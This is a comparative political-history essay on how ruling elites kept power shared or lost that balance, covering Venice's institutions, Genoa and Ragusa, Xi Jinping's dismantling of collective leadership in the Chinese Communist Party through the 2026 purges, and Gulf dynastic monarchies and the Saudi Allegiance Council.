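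Benefits to commoners are a weaker explanation for the later calm. Commoners shared in the profits of overseas trade, but they had better access to the best of that trade before the 1320s than after. The calm came only after the most violent years in the republic's internal history, from 1300 to 1355. Commoners may have gained in other ways, such as from the growth of wool and glass making. The nobles also had reason to relieve hunger, but Ceccarelli (2023), in *Plague and Politics in Genoa (1528-1664)*, finds that the rulers of both Genoa and Venice understood how plague, poverty and famine fed political unrest, so this understanding cannot explain why Venice was calmer.

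Repression probably mattered more. The Council of Ten had its own police force from 1319, and as few as twenty families controlled the council in the fourteenth century.

The lagoon protected Venice from foreign armies, and no enemy captured the city before 1797. This helps explain why the republic survived the War of the League of Cambrai, when a coalition of European powers overran most of its mainland territory in 1509. The water may also have made it harder for a plotter to bring in troops from outside, but it could not have stopped nobles inside the city from fighting in the streets.

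The nobles also had a common interest in keeping everyone else out of government. The historian Felix Gilbert pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1987 that about two thousand men monopolised power in a city of more than a hundred thousand. They had an overseas empire to defend and well-paid posts in it to distribute. They could have lost all of this in a serious split, but ruling groups elsewhere faced the same risk and split anyway.

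### The "myth of Venice"

Venice's reputation for harmony came partly from the Venetians themselves. After military defeats in the early sixteenth century, writers such as Gasparo Contarini praised the wisdom of the constitution and the selflessness of the nobles, partly to encourage the nobles to live up to this picture. Readers across Europe believed it. Historians call this picture the "myth of Venice", and many have attacked it since the 1970s.

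Donald Queller went through the records of fines and punishments for his 1986 book *The Venetian Patriciate*. He found nobles who sold their votes or joined a second queue to vote again. Men elected to dangerous or badly paid posts made excuses to avoid serving. Council members shouted abuse and pushed one another out of their seats.

Robert Finlay's *Politics in Renaissance Venice* (1980) draws on the diary of Marin Sanudo, a nobleman whose entries for 1496 to 1533 fill 58 printed volumes. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, Peter Burke highlights Sanudo's description of the "Switzers", poor nobles who sold their votes as Swiss mercenaries sold their military service. Their leaders tipped their hats to show whom to elect and tugged their beards to show whom to reject. Every day, leading nobles walked among the poorer ones on the Piazza San Marco and asked for their votes.

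Gilbert replied to Queller that the punishments also show how much the nobles valued their rules, because the nobles kept enforcing them. This is fair, but a long list of fines could come from a state that enforces its rules strictly or from one where people break them constantly.

Mousnier (1952) concluded in *Le trafic des offices à Venise* that the sale of offices in Venice affected only subordinate posts, and that the state kept these from becoming fully hereditary. Someone who pays for a minor post has a reason to want the system to continue. And if the rich have to bargain with poor nobles for votes, however disreputably, they still depend on them.

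At least one serious exception came during the War of the League of Cambrai, when the state needed money so badly that rich young men could practically buy seats in the Senate, the main debating body. The Senate lost influence, and the leading nobles moved to the Council of Ten. In the University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture*, the historian Filippo de Vivo describes an "oligarchy within the oligarchy" that held the powerful councils through wealth and patronage. But the ordinary members of the Great Council still had some power. De Vivo also records that the council rebelled in 1582 and 1628 and severely restricted the Ten.

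### Genoa and Florence

Genoa is a good comparison with Venice because it was also a rich maritime republic with a doge and a merchant nobility. Its older ruling families (the *nobili*) and those that had risen later (the *popolari*) fought so often that the city repeatedly came under partial foreign control. But Shaw (2018), in *Principles and Practice in the Civic Government of Fifteenth-Century Genoa*, found that everyday government generally ran by consensus between 1435 and 1464, even while rivals fought over the dogeship.

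In 1528 Andrea Doria led a revolt with Spanish backing, and the victors wrote a new constitution. It abolished the two labels and mixed all the noble families into 28 groups called *alberghi*. A great council of 400 was drawn by lot each year, with about 14 men from every group. The doge served for two years. To elect him, a series of committees used lots and two-thirds votes to produce a shortlist of four, and the great council then chose one by simple majority.

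On paper, Genoa's system looks much like Venice's. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, used the Genoese register of nobles to calculate its effects. The former *popolari*, now called new nobles, made up 53 percent of the approved names. If everyone voted with his faction, they had at least a 95 percent chance of a majority in the great council. They could then fill every vacancy among the eight governors, who ruled with the doge, and almost always choose the doge too. The remaining nobles, nearly half the total, could end up with no high office.

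The main reason is that the Genoese drew so many names. A random sample of 400 from fewer than about 2,000 nobles will closely resemble the whole, so a faction with a small majority of the nobles will get a small majority in the council and win every simple-majority vote. Venice used lots to pick very small committees, where luck matters more. A faction with 47 percent of a large electorate would get a majority among nine men drawn by lot about 43 percent of the time, but in Genoa's council less than 5 percent of the time. The *alberghi* made little difference, since the new nobles would still have had a majority more than 90 percent of the time without them.

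The old nobles could veto decisions that needed a two-thirds majority in the great council, but the council made few decisions that way. Within a few years the Genoese had returned to an informal rule under which the dogeship alternated between the factions and each faction supplied one of the two governors elected every six months. Turmoil followed the few times somebody ignored this rule. A revision in 1547 caused new tensions, and in 1576 the Genoese abolished the 28 groups and adopted a voting system that lasted until 1797.

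Genoa therefore shows that complicated voting rules do not bring peace by themselves. It is a poor test of the Venetian rules, though, because the Genoese version lacked the features that protected minorities in Venice. Genoa also had more hostile factions, and Spain influenced its politics. The informal rule of sharing offices equally, enforced by the fear of a revolt, did more for peace than the written constitution.

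Florence was another merchant republic that used lots to fill its offices, but the Medici family manipulated the system and came to dominate the city. So neither trade nor lots guaranteed that power stayed shared.

### Ragusa

Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, took the Venetian idea of short terms much further. Its nobles limited their rector, the head of state, to one month in office. He could hardly build a following in that time, and twelve terms a year gave many nobles a turn. The republic lasted from 1358, when Venetian rule ended, until the French abolished it in 1808.

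Ragusa's history suggests that a closed nobility could survive for centuries with almost no individual leadership. But it is not an independent test, because Venice had ruled Ragusa for about 150 years and influenced its institutions. Ragusa was also small, depended on trade, and paid tribute to stronger powers, first Hungary and then the Ottoman Empire. Its nobles had good reason to avoid quarrels that might lead one of these powers to intervene. Because Ragusa shared most of the other possible causes of Venetian stability, we can't use it to isolate the effect of short terms of office.

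### Costs and the end of the republic

Most Venetians had no part in the arrangement. Before the Serrata, a successful merchant could hope to join the rulers. Afterwards, families left the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate, and hardly any new ones joined. The main exception before the seventeenth century came in 1381, when the nobles admitted families that had helped defeat Genoa.

From 1646 Venice's nobles admitted new families for money, to help pay for the war with the Ottomans over Crete. The usual price of nobility was 100,000 ducats, which only the very rich could afford. More than a hundred families joined the nobility this way over the next seven decades.

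The closure may also have weakened the economy that supported the republic. Puga and Trefler connect the monopoly over the galleys with the nobles' gradual retreat from the sea. By 1500 the families who controlled the galleys were colluding to push down the price of wool in Spain and raise it in Venice. They also increasingly resisted the state's demands to use the ships for war.

When the Great Council voted to give up power on 12 May 1797, Napoleon's army already held the mainland, and the council lacked its legal quorum of 600. Venice's constitution probably had little to do with the defeat itself. France also overthrew the Genoese republic that year and Ragusa's eleven years later, though their constitutions differed from Venice's.

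### Which kind of stability?

The devices probably did least to keep the nobility as a whole in power. The nobles also admitted dangerous rivals before closing the council, repressed plots, and lived in a lagoon, and these facts explain their hold on power at least as well as the devices do. Genoa's nobles also ruled until 1797.

There is a better case that these devices kept power divided among many families. Trade and geography do not stop one rich family from taking over a republic, as the Medici did in Florence. Short terms, overlapping councils and the limits on the doge worked directly against such a takeover, and the Great Council used its votes to restrain the Council of Ten. A few families still held the best posts for generations, and five Contarini served as doge between 1623 and 1684, but no family came close to ruling alone.

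The evidence is mixed on whether the lottery of 1268 kept changes of office peaceful. It was already in use during the violence of 1300 to 1355, so it was not enough to prevent plots. It may have helped keep later elections peaceful, but by then the Ten was also hunting conspirators, and the nobles had become a closed class with much to lose. All three were in place together for more than four centuries, so nobody can separate their effects.

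## Why did collective leadership in the Chinese Communist Party not last?

The nobles of Venice wrote most of their limits on the doge into law, and elected officials enforced them. The men who rebuilt the Chinese Communist Party after Mao also wanted to stop one leader from dominating the rest, but they never wrote down the most important limits on the head of the party. Xi Jinping took that post in 2012, and by the end of 2022 he had broken or abolished most of the limits, written and unwritten.

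### The party's top bodies

On paper, the party's larger bodies elect the smaller ones that lead it. A National Congress of more than two thousand delegates meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which in 2022 had 205 full members and 171 non-voting alternates. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, which has about 25 members, and chooses from them the Politburo Standing Committee and the general secretary, who leads the party. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates party members.

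Power also flows downwards, because the top leaders decide who gets the other jobs that Central Committee members hold, such as running a province or a ministry. In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, Shirk calls this two-way relationship "reciprocal accountability" and compares it to the one between a pope and the cardinals who elect popes. Unlike a cardinal, who keeps his vote until he turns 80 whatever the pope thinks of him, a Central Committee member can lose his job and his seat together. The committee is also badly placed to supervise the top leaders, because it has no subcommittees and met only seven times in the five years to 2017.

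Since the early 1990s the party's leader has usually held three posts: general secretary, chairman of the Central Military Commission and state president. Before 1989 the presidency was largely ceremonial, and Deng Xiaoping ran the military commission without being general secretary. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that year, Deng arranged for his new general secretary, Jiang Zemin, to hold all three posts to protect him from rivals.

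### Which limits were written down

The state constitution limited the president to two five-year terms, but not the general secretary or the chairman of the military commission, the two posts that carried real power. Lower officials could serve at most two five-year terms in a post and three at the same rank, and they had written retirement ages. According to Shirk, Hu Jintao's advisers hoped he would add a two-term limit for the general secretary to the party constitution, but he never did.

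| Practice | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A party congress every five years | Party constitution | Continues |
| Two terms as president | State constitution | Ended in 2018 |
| Two terms as general secretary | Unwritten | Ended in 2022 |
| Retirement from the Politburo at 70 (from 1997), then 68 (from 2002) | Unwritten | Held in 2017, ended in 2022 |
| A successor chosen at least five years ahead | Unwritten | Ended in 2017 |
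| Polls of the Central Committee before it elected leaders | Unwritten; used in 2007 and 2012 | Ended in 2017 |
| No prosecution of Standing Committee members | Unwritten | Ended in 2014 |
| Balance among factions, with a say for retired leaders | Informal | Faded between 2012 and 2022 |

The retirement age began as a way to remove political rivals. In 1997 Jiang used a limit of 70 to push out Qiao Shi but exempted himself, although he was 71. In 2002 the party lowered the limit to 68, which removed the popular Li Ruihuan. The new limit then applied to everyone in the Politburo for fifteen years. Like the Venetian habit of electing old doges, it shortened leaders' time in office without a formal term limit, but a Chinese leader could change the age or make an exception.

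Choosing the successor early was Deng's idea. He had called it "feudal" for a leader to name his own heir, but he chose Jiang's. In 1992 the party put Hu Jintao, aged 49, on the Standing Committee. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith 2021) reports that Qiao Shi, as he was leaving office in 1997, told senior party members that Deng had picked Hu and that the Standing Committee had agreed. Jiang probably preferred his aide Zeng Qinghong, but could no longer back out. This story rests on an unofficial account published outside China, so it may not be exact, but it fits the outcome and shows how publicity can make a promise harder to break. Having an heir already in place also weakens the incumbent, because officials have a second person to please.

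Balance among factions was even less formal. In the 1980s Deng relied on two reformers, the general secretary Hu Yaobang and the premier Zhao Ziyang, while conservatives grouped around the veteran Chen Yun kept control of much of the party organization. Zhao could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, the most important economic agency, and Hu was formally in charge of ideology but did not control the Propaganda Department. As Fewsmith points out, a balance like this shifts whenever somebody dies or falls from power. The balance also pushed the two sides further apart during the 1980s, which contributed to the crisis of 1989.

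The last practice was that the party did not prosecute current or former members of the Standing Committee. This let them steal, but it also made retirement safe. Without this protection, a leader who expected his successor to arrest him would have had a strong reason never to leave office.

### Stalemate under Hu Jintao

Hu became general secretary in 2002, in what was then the most orderly transfer of power in the history of the People's Republic, but he gained little power with the office. Shortly before the congress, Jiang arranged for the party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai to join the Standing Committee, which grew from seven members to nine. He also chaired the military commission until 2004 and promoted two generals, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, to vice-chairmen. Hu never managed to put his own men in those two posts in his ten years in office. The official press had called Jiang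 the "core" of the leadership, but it never used the word for Hu.

Each member of the Standing Committee ran his own area of policy. The party said in 2007 that this division of responsibilities would "prevent arbitrary decision-making by a single top leader", and it did. But according to Shirk, members avoided questioning one another's conduct for fear of causing a split, and traded support instead. Each large bureaucracy had a patron on the committee and used him to get more money and staff. Economic reform stalled, and corruption spread through the party and the army.

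The Standing Committee restrained the leader well enough, but nobody restrained its other members. Deng had feared a different failure. The lack of restraint on these members made one-man control look like a solution.

The stalemate ended in scandal. Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who ran the city of Chongqing, was openly campaigning for promotion by cracking down on crime and reviving Maoist songs. Neither Hu nor the Standing Committee stopped him. In February 2012 Bo's police chief fled to an American consulate, where he said that Bo's wife might have been involved in killing a British businessman. This forced the leadership to act, and it arrested Bo. That year Hu's closest aide, Ling Jihua, also lost his post after his son died in a Ferrari crash. The party later accused Ling of organising an unofficial "election" among senior officials to promote himself.

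### From fighting corruption to removing rivals

Xi took over in November 2012 with few close allies. At least three of the seven members of the new Standing Committee came from Jiang's network, and Fewsmith thinks Jiang and others expected to guide Xi for some years before he ruled on his own. But unlike Hu, Xi commanded the armed forces from the start, because Hu gave up the military commission immediately.

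On 6 December, less than a month after the congress, investigators detained Li Chuncheng, a deputy party secretary of Sichuan province. Li had worked closely with Zhou Yongkang, who had just retired from the Standing Committee, where he had controlled the police and courts. Fewsmith infers from the timing that the leadership had already decided to go after Zhou, and that retired leaders, including Zhou's own patron Jiang, must have agreed. Nobody outside the leadership has seen a record of that decision, but a new general secretary with few allies probably could not have attacked a man of Zhou's rank without wide consent.

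The party announced the case against Zhou in July 2014, a month after it had moved against Xu Caihou. It moved against Guo Boxiong in 2015. Xu and Guo were former military vice-chairmen, who ranked with members of the Standing Committee, so within about a year Xi had ended immunity for former leaders on both the civilian and the military side. Xu had approved the promotion of 83 officers to full general, and his fall put all their careers in doubt.

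By late 2017 the discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million party members. Much of the corruption was real, and the campaign was popular. But corruption was so common that the people who controlled the investigations could choose which of many guilty officials to pursue. Xi accused six senior figures of both corruption and plotting to seize power: Zhou, Bo, Ling, Xu, Guo and Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member whom many had seen as a possible successor. He published no details of any plot, so the conspiracies are not well established, although the prosecutions are.

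Xi also took over work his colleagues used to do. He chaired eight of the party's "leading small groups", the committees that coordinate policy across ministries. One of them, on economic and other reforms, met about once a month and issued specific policies, which reduced the role of the premier's cabinet. In 2016 the party gave Xi the title of "core". It also publicly criticised the Communist Youth League, the organisation through which Hu and many of his followers had risen.

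### The 2017 congress and the 2018 vote

Before the congress of October 2017, the party had removed 17 full members of the Central Committee for corruption or indiscipline. The previous record was four, in 2007.

Xi also changed how the party chose its leaders. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held advisory polls before the formal election, and Xi is widely believed to have become heir because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. In 2017 the party replaced the polls with interviews. Xi spoke to 57 current and retired leaders, other leaders consulted 258 officials, and the heads of the military commission met 32 officers. The state news agency said that vote-buying and personal ties had spoiled the polls. That may be true, but interviews also reveal who supports whom. An official who opposed Xi's candidate would have had to say so to Xi or one of his colleagues.

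Only 78 of the 205 full members of the old Central Committee (38 percent) kept their seats, compared with about half at a normal congress. Turnover was greatest among the army's 40 members. Of these, 27 left, including 11 who were below the retirement age of 65, which Fewsmith says had never happened before. Nine or ten of the fifteen new Politburo members, depending on the count, had close ties to Xi.

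Xi still kept some of the rules. His ally Wang Qishan, who had run the anti-corruption campaign, retired from the Standing Committee because he was over 68, though Xi soon made him state vice-president. The Standing Committee kept seven seats, and Xi did not fill it with his own followers. Shirk suggests Xi left a factional balance in place at the top to avoid a backlash from officials who had lost patronage and security.

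The most important break was that the party congress promoted nobody who was both young enough and senior enough to be the next leader. In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency.

Xi did not legally need that vote to stay in charge. He could have handed the presidency to someone else in 2023 and remained head of the party and the army. But the new president would then have held one of the three top posts and dealt with foreign governments as head of state. Xi's decision to seek the vote suggests that the written rule was at least an inconvenience, whereas he could simply ignore the unwritten ones.

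### The third term

According to Fewsmith, six of the eight Politburo members young enough for promotion at the 2022 congress were already close associates of Xi. Xi, then 69, took a third term as general secretary and military chairman and filled the Standing Committee with his allies. The legislature gave him a third term as president the following March. General Zhang Youxia stayed in the Politburo at 72. Li Keqiang, the premier, and Wang Yang, another senior figure with ties to Hu, left the Central Committee at 67, although the old rule would have let both stay. After the congress, officials could no longer tell from their age whether they would keep their jobs.

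Jiang Zemin died a few weeks after the congress, and Hu Jintao had not interfered with Xi since retiring, so no former leader remained who could easily have rallied opposition.

### The purges of 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the party appointed six officers to serve under Xi on the military commission. Five of them have since lost their posts. Li Shangfu was removed as defence minister in 2023, and the party expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua in 2025. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Both lost their seats on the state's version of the commission in August, which left two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

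On 21 September the Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party and the army. The official notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions only "serious discipline and law violations". *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the allegations as disloyalty and corruption. The party has released no evidence that would let outsiders judge either charge.

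The Central Committee confirmed these and other expulsions at its meeting in late October. Caixin's summary of the personnel changes, *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026), lists 33 people expelled from the party, 24 of them full members of the committee and nine alternates. The 33 included Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member. Ten alternates moved up to full membership, fewer than half the number needed to fill the empty seats.

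The meeting also elected General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that Zhang is the only member of the military commission apart from Xi, and that the Politburo had no serving officer until his promotion. Zhang's career shows how Xi chose people. He joined the commission in 2017 although he had never sat on the Central Committee, which is normally required, and he oversees discipline within the armed forces.

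According to an article in The Diplomat, summarised in IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), the party has removed 37 full members and 15 alternates since 2022. The 37 are 18 percent of the full members elected in 2022. The corresponding figure before the 2017 congress was 8 percent, and the party still has about a year to remove more.

Attendance is harder to interpret, because an absence can mean illness as well as disgrace. Xinhua reported that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The total of 279 was down from 315 a year earlier and was reportedly the lowest share of the committee since 1978. Some of the missing had lost their seats, but IANS says that nearly 20 other full members were also absent and that only three of them were formally under investigation.

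The case of Hu Chunhua, once a favourite to succeed Xi, is a warning against reading too much into an official's absence. He was missing from his expected seat at a ceremony before the October meeting, and rumours spread that he had disappeared. State television then showed him at the meeting, according to *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低* (黃, 2026), a report from the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

Whether the purges show that Xi is strong or weak is also disputed. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) concludes that they strengthen his control of the army but leave key posts vacant and raise doubts about its readiness for war. Zhang Youxia had been a close ally, and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age. A leader who removes his own appointees may be powerful enough to remove anyone, or he may have found that he cannot trust the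 people he promoted, and both could easily be true. The public record contains no sign that colleagues forced any of these decisions on Xi.

The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. Xi has chaired meetings of the Politburo and its Standing Committee to prepare for it, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). Wu writes that most observers expect him to take a fourth term. He will be 74, and the party has not publicly named a successor.

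### Did China have institutions to lose?

In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Nathan used the phrase "authoritarian resilience" to explain why the party had survived when many others had fallen. He argued that succession increasingly followed norms, that officials rose more by merit and less by faction, that government bodies had more specialised roles, and that people had more ways to take part in politics. His best evidence was Hu's succession in 2002, which the party had arranged years ahead and carried out as planned.

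Shirk largely accepts that China had more than thirty years of institutionalised collective leadership. On this view, Xi was able to reverse it because the rules for the top post were unwritten, retired leaders could meddle, and neither the legislature nor the courts could check the party. If so, the system might have survived with better rules, and Shirk thought in 2018 that it could still return with a stronger legislature and legal system.

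Fewsmith thinks Nathan and others mistook norms and balances of power for institutions. Fewsmith defines an institution as a rule that leaders widely accept and cannot easily change, and the party had no independent body to enforce such rules. Every leader since Deng tried to put his own people in the key posts. Jiang largely succeeded, Hu failed because Jiang stopped him, and Xi succeeded faster than anyone. On this account, collective leadership under Hu resulted mostly from his weakness.

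The succession of 2002 supports Fewsmith's view better than Nathan's, because Deng had personally decided it ten years earlier and Jiang kept as much power as he could. The handover of 2012, which brought Xi to power, is the only one in which the party chose a leader without Deng. Xi was also the first leader who had to decide whether to leave when Deng's authority no longer supported the timetable, and he stayed. Two handovers, both under some influence from Deng, are weak evidence that succession had been institutionalised.

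Some facts fit Fewsmith's account less well. Xi lost his most useful ally to the retirement age in 2017, and he had the constitution amended to keep the presidency. A leader under no constraint would have kept the ally and skipped the amendment. The rules seem to have slowed him down, perhaps by five years. Fewsmith and Shirk also differ less than their vocabulary suggests, because Shirk also lists the lack of outside enforcement as a cause. They disagree mainly about whether the outcome could have been different. Fewsmith doubts that a Leninist party can accept an independent enforcer without destroying what makes the party work.

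A third explanation is that the elite wanted a stronger leader. Under Hu, the party had suffered from corruption and drift, and Bo Xilai had openly challenged its discipline. The elite then shrank the Standing Committee, gave Xi command of the army at once and agreed to prosecute Zhou, which suggests they thought the central leadership had become too weak. Shirk reports that both the elite and the public welcomed Xi's more forceful style.

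This explanation is convincing for 2012 to 2014 but much less so afterwards. A retired leader who agreed to the arrest of Zhou Yongkang had not thereby agreed to abolish term limits, or to lose his own influence over appointments. Consent is also hard to tell from fear once the discipline commission is investigating people's families and friends, and Shirk herself writes that Xi managed to "convince (or intimidate)" the others. The most plausible history combines the explanations. Colleagues gave Xi extra power to solve a real problem, and because no one could enforce the limits on it, he used it to remove the people who might have taken it back.

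### Svolik's forecast

Svolik published his theory in the year Xi took office. He wrote that Xi would be "expected to serve no more than two five-year terms" and would answer to party institutions that balanced two large coalitions and various regional and organisational interests. According to Shirk, Svolik also questioned whether these arrangements would bind Xi as they had bound his predecessors, so Svolik was less confident than this forecast alone suggests. The forecast was still clearly failing within six years.

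In 2012, an observer who ignored the formal rules and counted factions would probably have made the same forecast as he did. The balance of power looked fairly even, since Xi had few allies on the Standing Committee, Jiang's network was strong, and the retired leaders were still active. This weakens the simplest defence, that he misapplied a sound theory. According to that theory, rules hold only while colleagues can credibly threaten to remove the leader, so an observer should look at the balance of power instead of the rules.

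So the theory's main variable is hard to observe until somebody tests it. Outsiders could count how many leaders had ties to Jiang, but they couldn't tell how many would risk their careers for one another. Hardly any seem to have been willing to. The theory is therefore better at explaining a power grab afterwards than at predicting one.

China is stronger evidence for Svolik's other model, in which a leader takes power in small steps and each one makes the next easier. It also suggests that an institution that gathers information strengthens whoever controls it. In the Boix and Svolik model, a council helps the allies find out what the leader is doing, but in China the discipline commission helped the leader find out what his allies had been doing. After a decade of unchecked corruption, it had plenty of wrongdoing to uncover.

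### Why didn't his colleagues stop him?

Xi's colleagues had their best chance to restrain him between 2012 and 2014, when he had few followers in high office and his predecessors still had influence. But the first cases, against Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang, did not look like a power grab. Bo had already been removed from office and Zhou had retired. Both were unpopular and probably corrupt, so defending them would have meant defending corruption.

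An invented example shows how someone can rationally delay resistance until it is too late. Suppose a leader will take power in four steps, and a colleague loses 10 units at each step. If the colleague resists and wins, he avoids or recovers all his losses, but if he fails, he loses a further 30. At the start, resistance has a 50 percent chance of success.

- If he thinks the first step is also the last, resisting saves him 5 on average and costs him 15, so he does nothing.
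- If he knows that all four steps are coming, resisting saves him 20 and costs him 15, so he should resist.
- After two steps the chance of success has fallen to 30 percent. He now knows where this is leading, but resisting saves him 12 and costs him 21, so he again does nothing.

This may be roughly what happened. Xi's intention to stay became obvious only in 2017 and 2018, when his associates already held most of the new Politburo seats.

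The leader's colleagues could not easily unite to defend the party's norms, because nobody could be sure what counted as a violation. Shirk says the 2017 congress followed the custom of promoting the most senior Politburo members to the Standing Committee. Fewsmith says the same congress cast doubt on that custom, and that the 2012 congress had already passed over eligible members. If two leading specialists disagree about whether the party kept a rule, party members could hardly have treated a breach of it as a signal to act together.

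Senior officials found it difficult to act together anyway. Xi revived the practice of making them criticise themselves and declare their loyalty in front of one another, and the party forbade "improper discussion" of central policies. Each official had reason to hope that somebody else would object first, which is the free-riding problem that affects any large ruling group. Many also had something to hide. An official with corrupt relatives who spoke up for collective leadership could soon be investigated on charges that might well be true.

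Other officials benefited from the change. Every purge opened posts, and Xi could fill them from a party of tens of millions. In 2017 he put two men in the Politburo who had never been on the Central Committee. Nearly any senior Chinese official could be replaced, while Venetian nobles were hard to replace because the Great Council was closed to newcomers.

Some colleagues may have resisted Xi. He says that six of them plotted against him, but a leader who wants to destroy his rivals has every reason to say so, and secrecy makes the claim impossible to check. Shirk thought in 2018 that resistance might reach a critical mass during Xi's second term, once his ambition was in the open, because officials valued term limits as protection for their own careers. No such resistance became visible at the 2022 congress or afterwards.

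Xi now has less reason to leave than any of his predecessors had. Jiang and Hu could retire knowing that the party did not prosecute its former leaders. Xi ended that practice, and the many friends and relatives of the people he has purged might want his successor to prosecute him too.

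## What held Gulf ruling families together, and what did their family councils do?

A Gulf ruler who fills the top posts from his own family has far fewer candidates than Xi Jinping does, and the relatives he passes over keep their rank, their money and often a claim to the throne.

The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *All in the Family* (1999) that Middle Eastern monarchies survive if they are dynastic, with the ruling family "monopolizing the key offices of the state".

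### How the theory works

The ruling family first takes the most important cabinet posts, usually the premiership, defence, interior and foreign affairs. An officer who wants to overthrow the king then has to get past a minister who would lose his own post if the king fell.

The same ministries help settle quarrels. A ruler needs his relatives' support to win and keep the throne, and in return he gives offices even to men who opposed him. Suppose a prince who has lost a succession dispute could fight on with the help of some army officers. He has a 20 percent chance of winning a throne worth 50 to him and gets nothing if he fails, so fighting on is worth 10. He would fight if the winner offered him nothing, but would accept a ministry worth 15 instead.

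Relatives who are not competing to rule tend to join whoever looks likely to win, because the winner hands out the posts and those who back him late can expect the worst ones. Once one claimant is clearly ahead, his support grows quickly, and the dispute usually ends before anyone brings in outsiders.

Finally, the family can remove a ruler who endangers its hold on the state. In most of these families, the relatives agree on a ruler rather than automatically giving the throne to the eldest son. Because those relatives also run the ministries he would need to resist them, he answers to the family, though not to anyone else.

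The weak point is that the king could later take back the ministry that the defeated prince accepts. The ministry is worth 15 to the prince only if he expects to keep it, and no court will protect him. His best protection is a ministry that comes with armed men.

### Kuwait in 1938

Herb traces the system to Kuwait. The emir, Ahmad al-Jaber, had given most of his relatives little share in government. In 1938 leading merchants set up an elected legislative council, and Abdullah al-Salem, a discontented member of the family, presided over it. The council tried to take over the state's finances, and the emir dissolved it after about six months. Yom and Gause write in *Resilient Royals* (2012) that the family came close to losing power.

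Afterwards the emir put his relatives in charge of government departments. This broke up the most dangerous alliance he faced, between merchants who wanted a say in government and sheikhs who wanted a share of power. Aristotle had described similar alliances in Greek oligarchies. Abdullah al-Salem became emir himself in 1950.

Other Gulf families adopted similar arrangements as oil income paid for larger governments, which had more posts to fill. Herb notes that dynastic monarchy exists in its full form only in oil-rich countries.

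### The monarchies that fell

Herb compared the dynastic monarchies with others in the region:

| | Survived | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Dynastic | Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | None |
| Not dynastic | Jordan, Morocco, Oman | Egypt (1952), Iraq (1958), Libya (1969), Afghanistan (1973), Iran (1979) |

In the second group, the king balanced the army, the parliament and the parties against one another, and the monarchy fell if he failed to keep them balanced. The kings of Libya and Afghanistan kept their relatives out of the key posts.

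If family rule made no difference and five of the thirteen monarchies had fallen at random, the chance that all five were non-dynastic would be only about 4 percent. But the thirteen are not independent cases, because the five dynastic monarchies are neighbours that learned from one another, and Britain and later the United States protected all of them.

The dynastic monarchies also all have oil. *Durable, Yet Different* (Bank, Richter and Sunik, 2014) concludes that nobody can separate the effect of family rule from that of oil income. That is slightly too pessimistic, because four non-dynastic monarchies also had oil, and of these Iraq, Libya and Iran fell and only Oman survived. Family rule is therefore associated with survival even among the oil producers.

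There is no good historical example of a dynastic monarchy without oil. The closest may be the Federation of South Arabia, a group of sheikhdoms and sultanates around Aden. Yom and Gause say it resembled the United Arab Emirates but had no oil, and it did not survive Britain's withdrawal in 1967. This is only one case, but it suggests that family rule may not be enough by itself to keep a monarchy in power.

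Oman is difficult for Herb's theory to explain. Sultan Qaboos, who ruled from 1970 to 2020, did not fill the government with his relatives and had no clear heir, yet he faced few serious threats in his later decades. In a review of Herb's book, Allen McDuffee argued that oil money explains Oman better than the theory does.

Herb included monarchies that fell in his analysis. *Arab Monarchism in Comparative-Historical Perspective* criticises much of the later research for treating the eight surviving Arab monarchies as typical, although more than half a dozen monarchies in the Middle East fell between the 1950s and the 1970s.

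### What the family councils could do on paper

The bargaining in Herb's theory is informal. Princes meet in one another's palaces, and nobody publishes a list of who has a say. Several families also set up formal councils, but Khalaf (2005), in *Problems of Succession in the GCC States*, argues that these "wield no real power" and that a small "ruling core" makes the decisions. In Saudi Arabia the core was a group of brothers, and in Oman it was one man.

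The most elaborate council is the Saudi Allegiance Council, which King Abdullah created in 2006. Saudi Arabia's *Succession Commission Law* (2006) gives a seat to every son of the kingdom's founder, Abdulaziz ibn Saud. If a son has died, is too ill or declines, the king appoints one of that man's sons. The king also appoints one of his own sons and one of the crown prince's. The council has had about 35 members.

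Its main task is to choose the crown prince. A new king proposes up to three candidates, and the council can accept one of them or reject them all and nominate someone else. If the king objects to its nominee, the council decides between that man and the king's choice by majority vote. A king could therefore have to accept an heir he did not want. The ballot is secret, which should protect princes who vote against him.

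The council can also replace a king who is too ill to rule. It asks for a report from five doctors, three of whom it chooses from the deans of the country's medical colleges. If they find that the king will not recover, the crown prince takes the throne within 24 hours.

Other articles undo much of this. The council can meet only with the king's consent, although the chairman must call a meeting when the king has died or seems unable to rule. The king appoints the secretary general. As the founder's sons die, he chooses which grandsons replace them, so each death gives him more influence over the membership. The council can find a king too ill to rule, but it cannot remove him for ruling badly, and it has no legal way to protect a crown prince whom the king wants to dismiss.

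According to Dawn's *Riyadh unveils rules for succession* (2007), further rules let two thirds of the council's members expel a "transgressing" prince. This power could protect the council from a troublemaker, or help a king with a large majority remove his last opponents.

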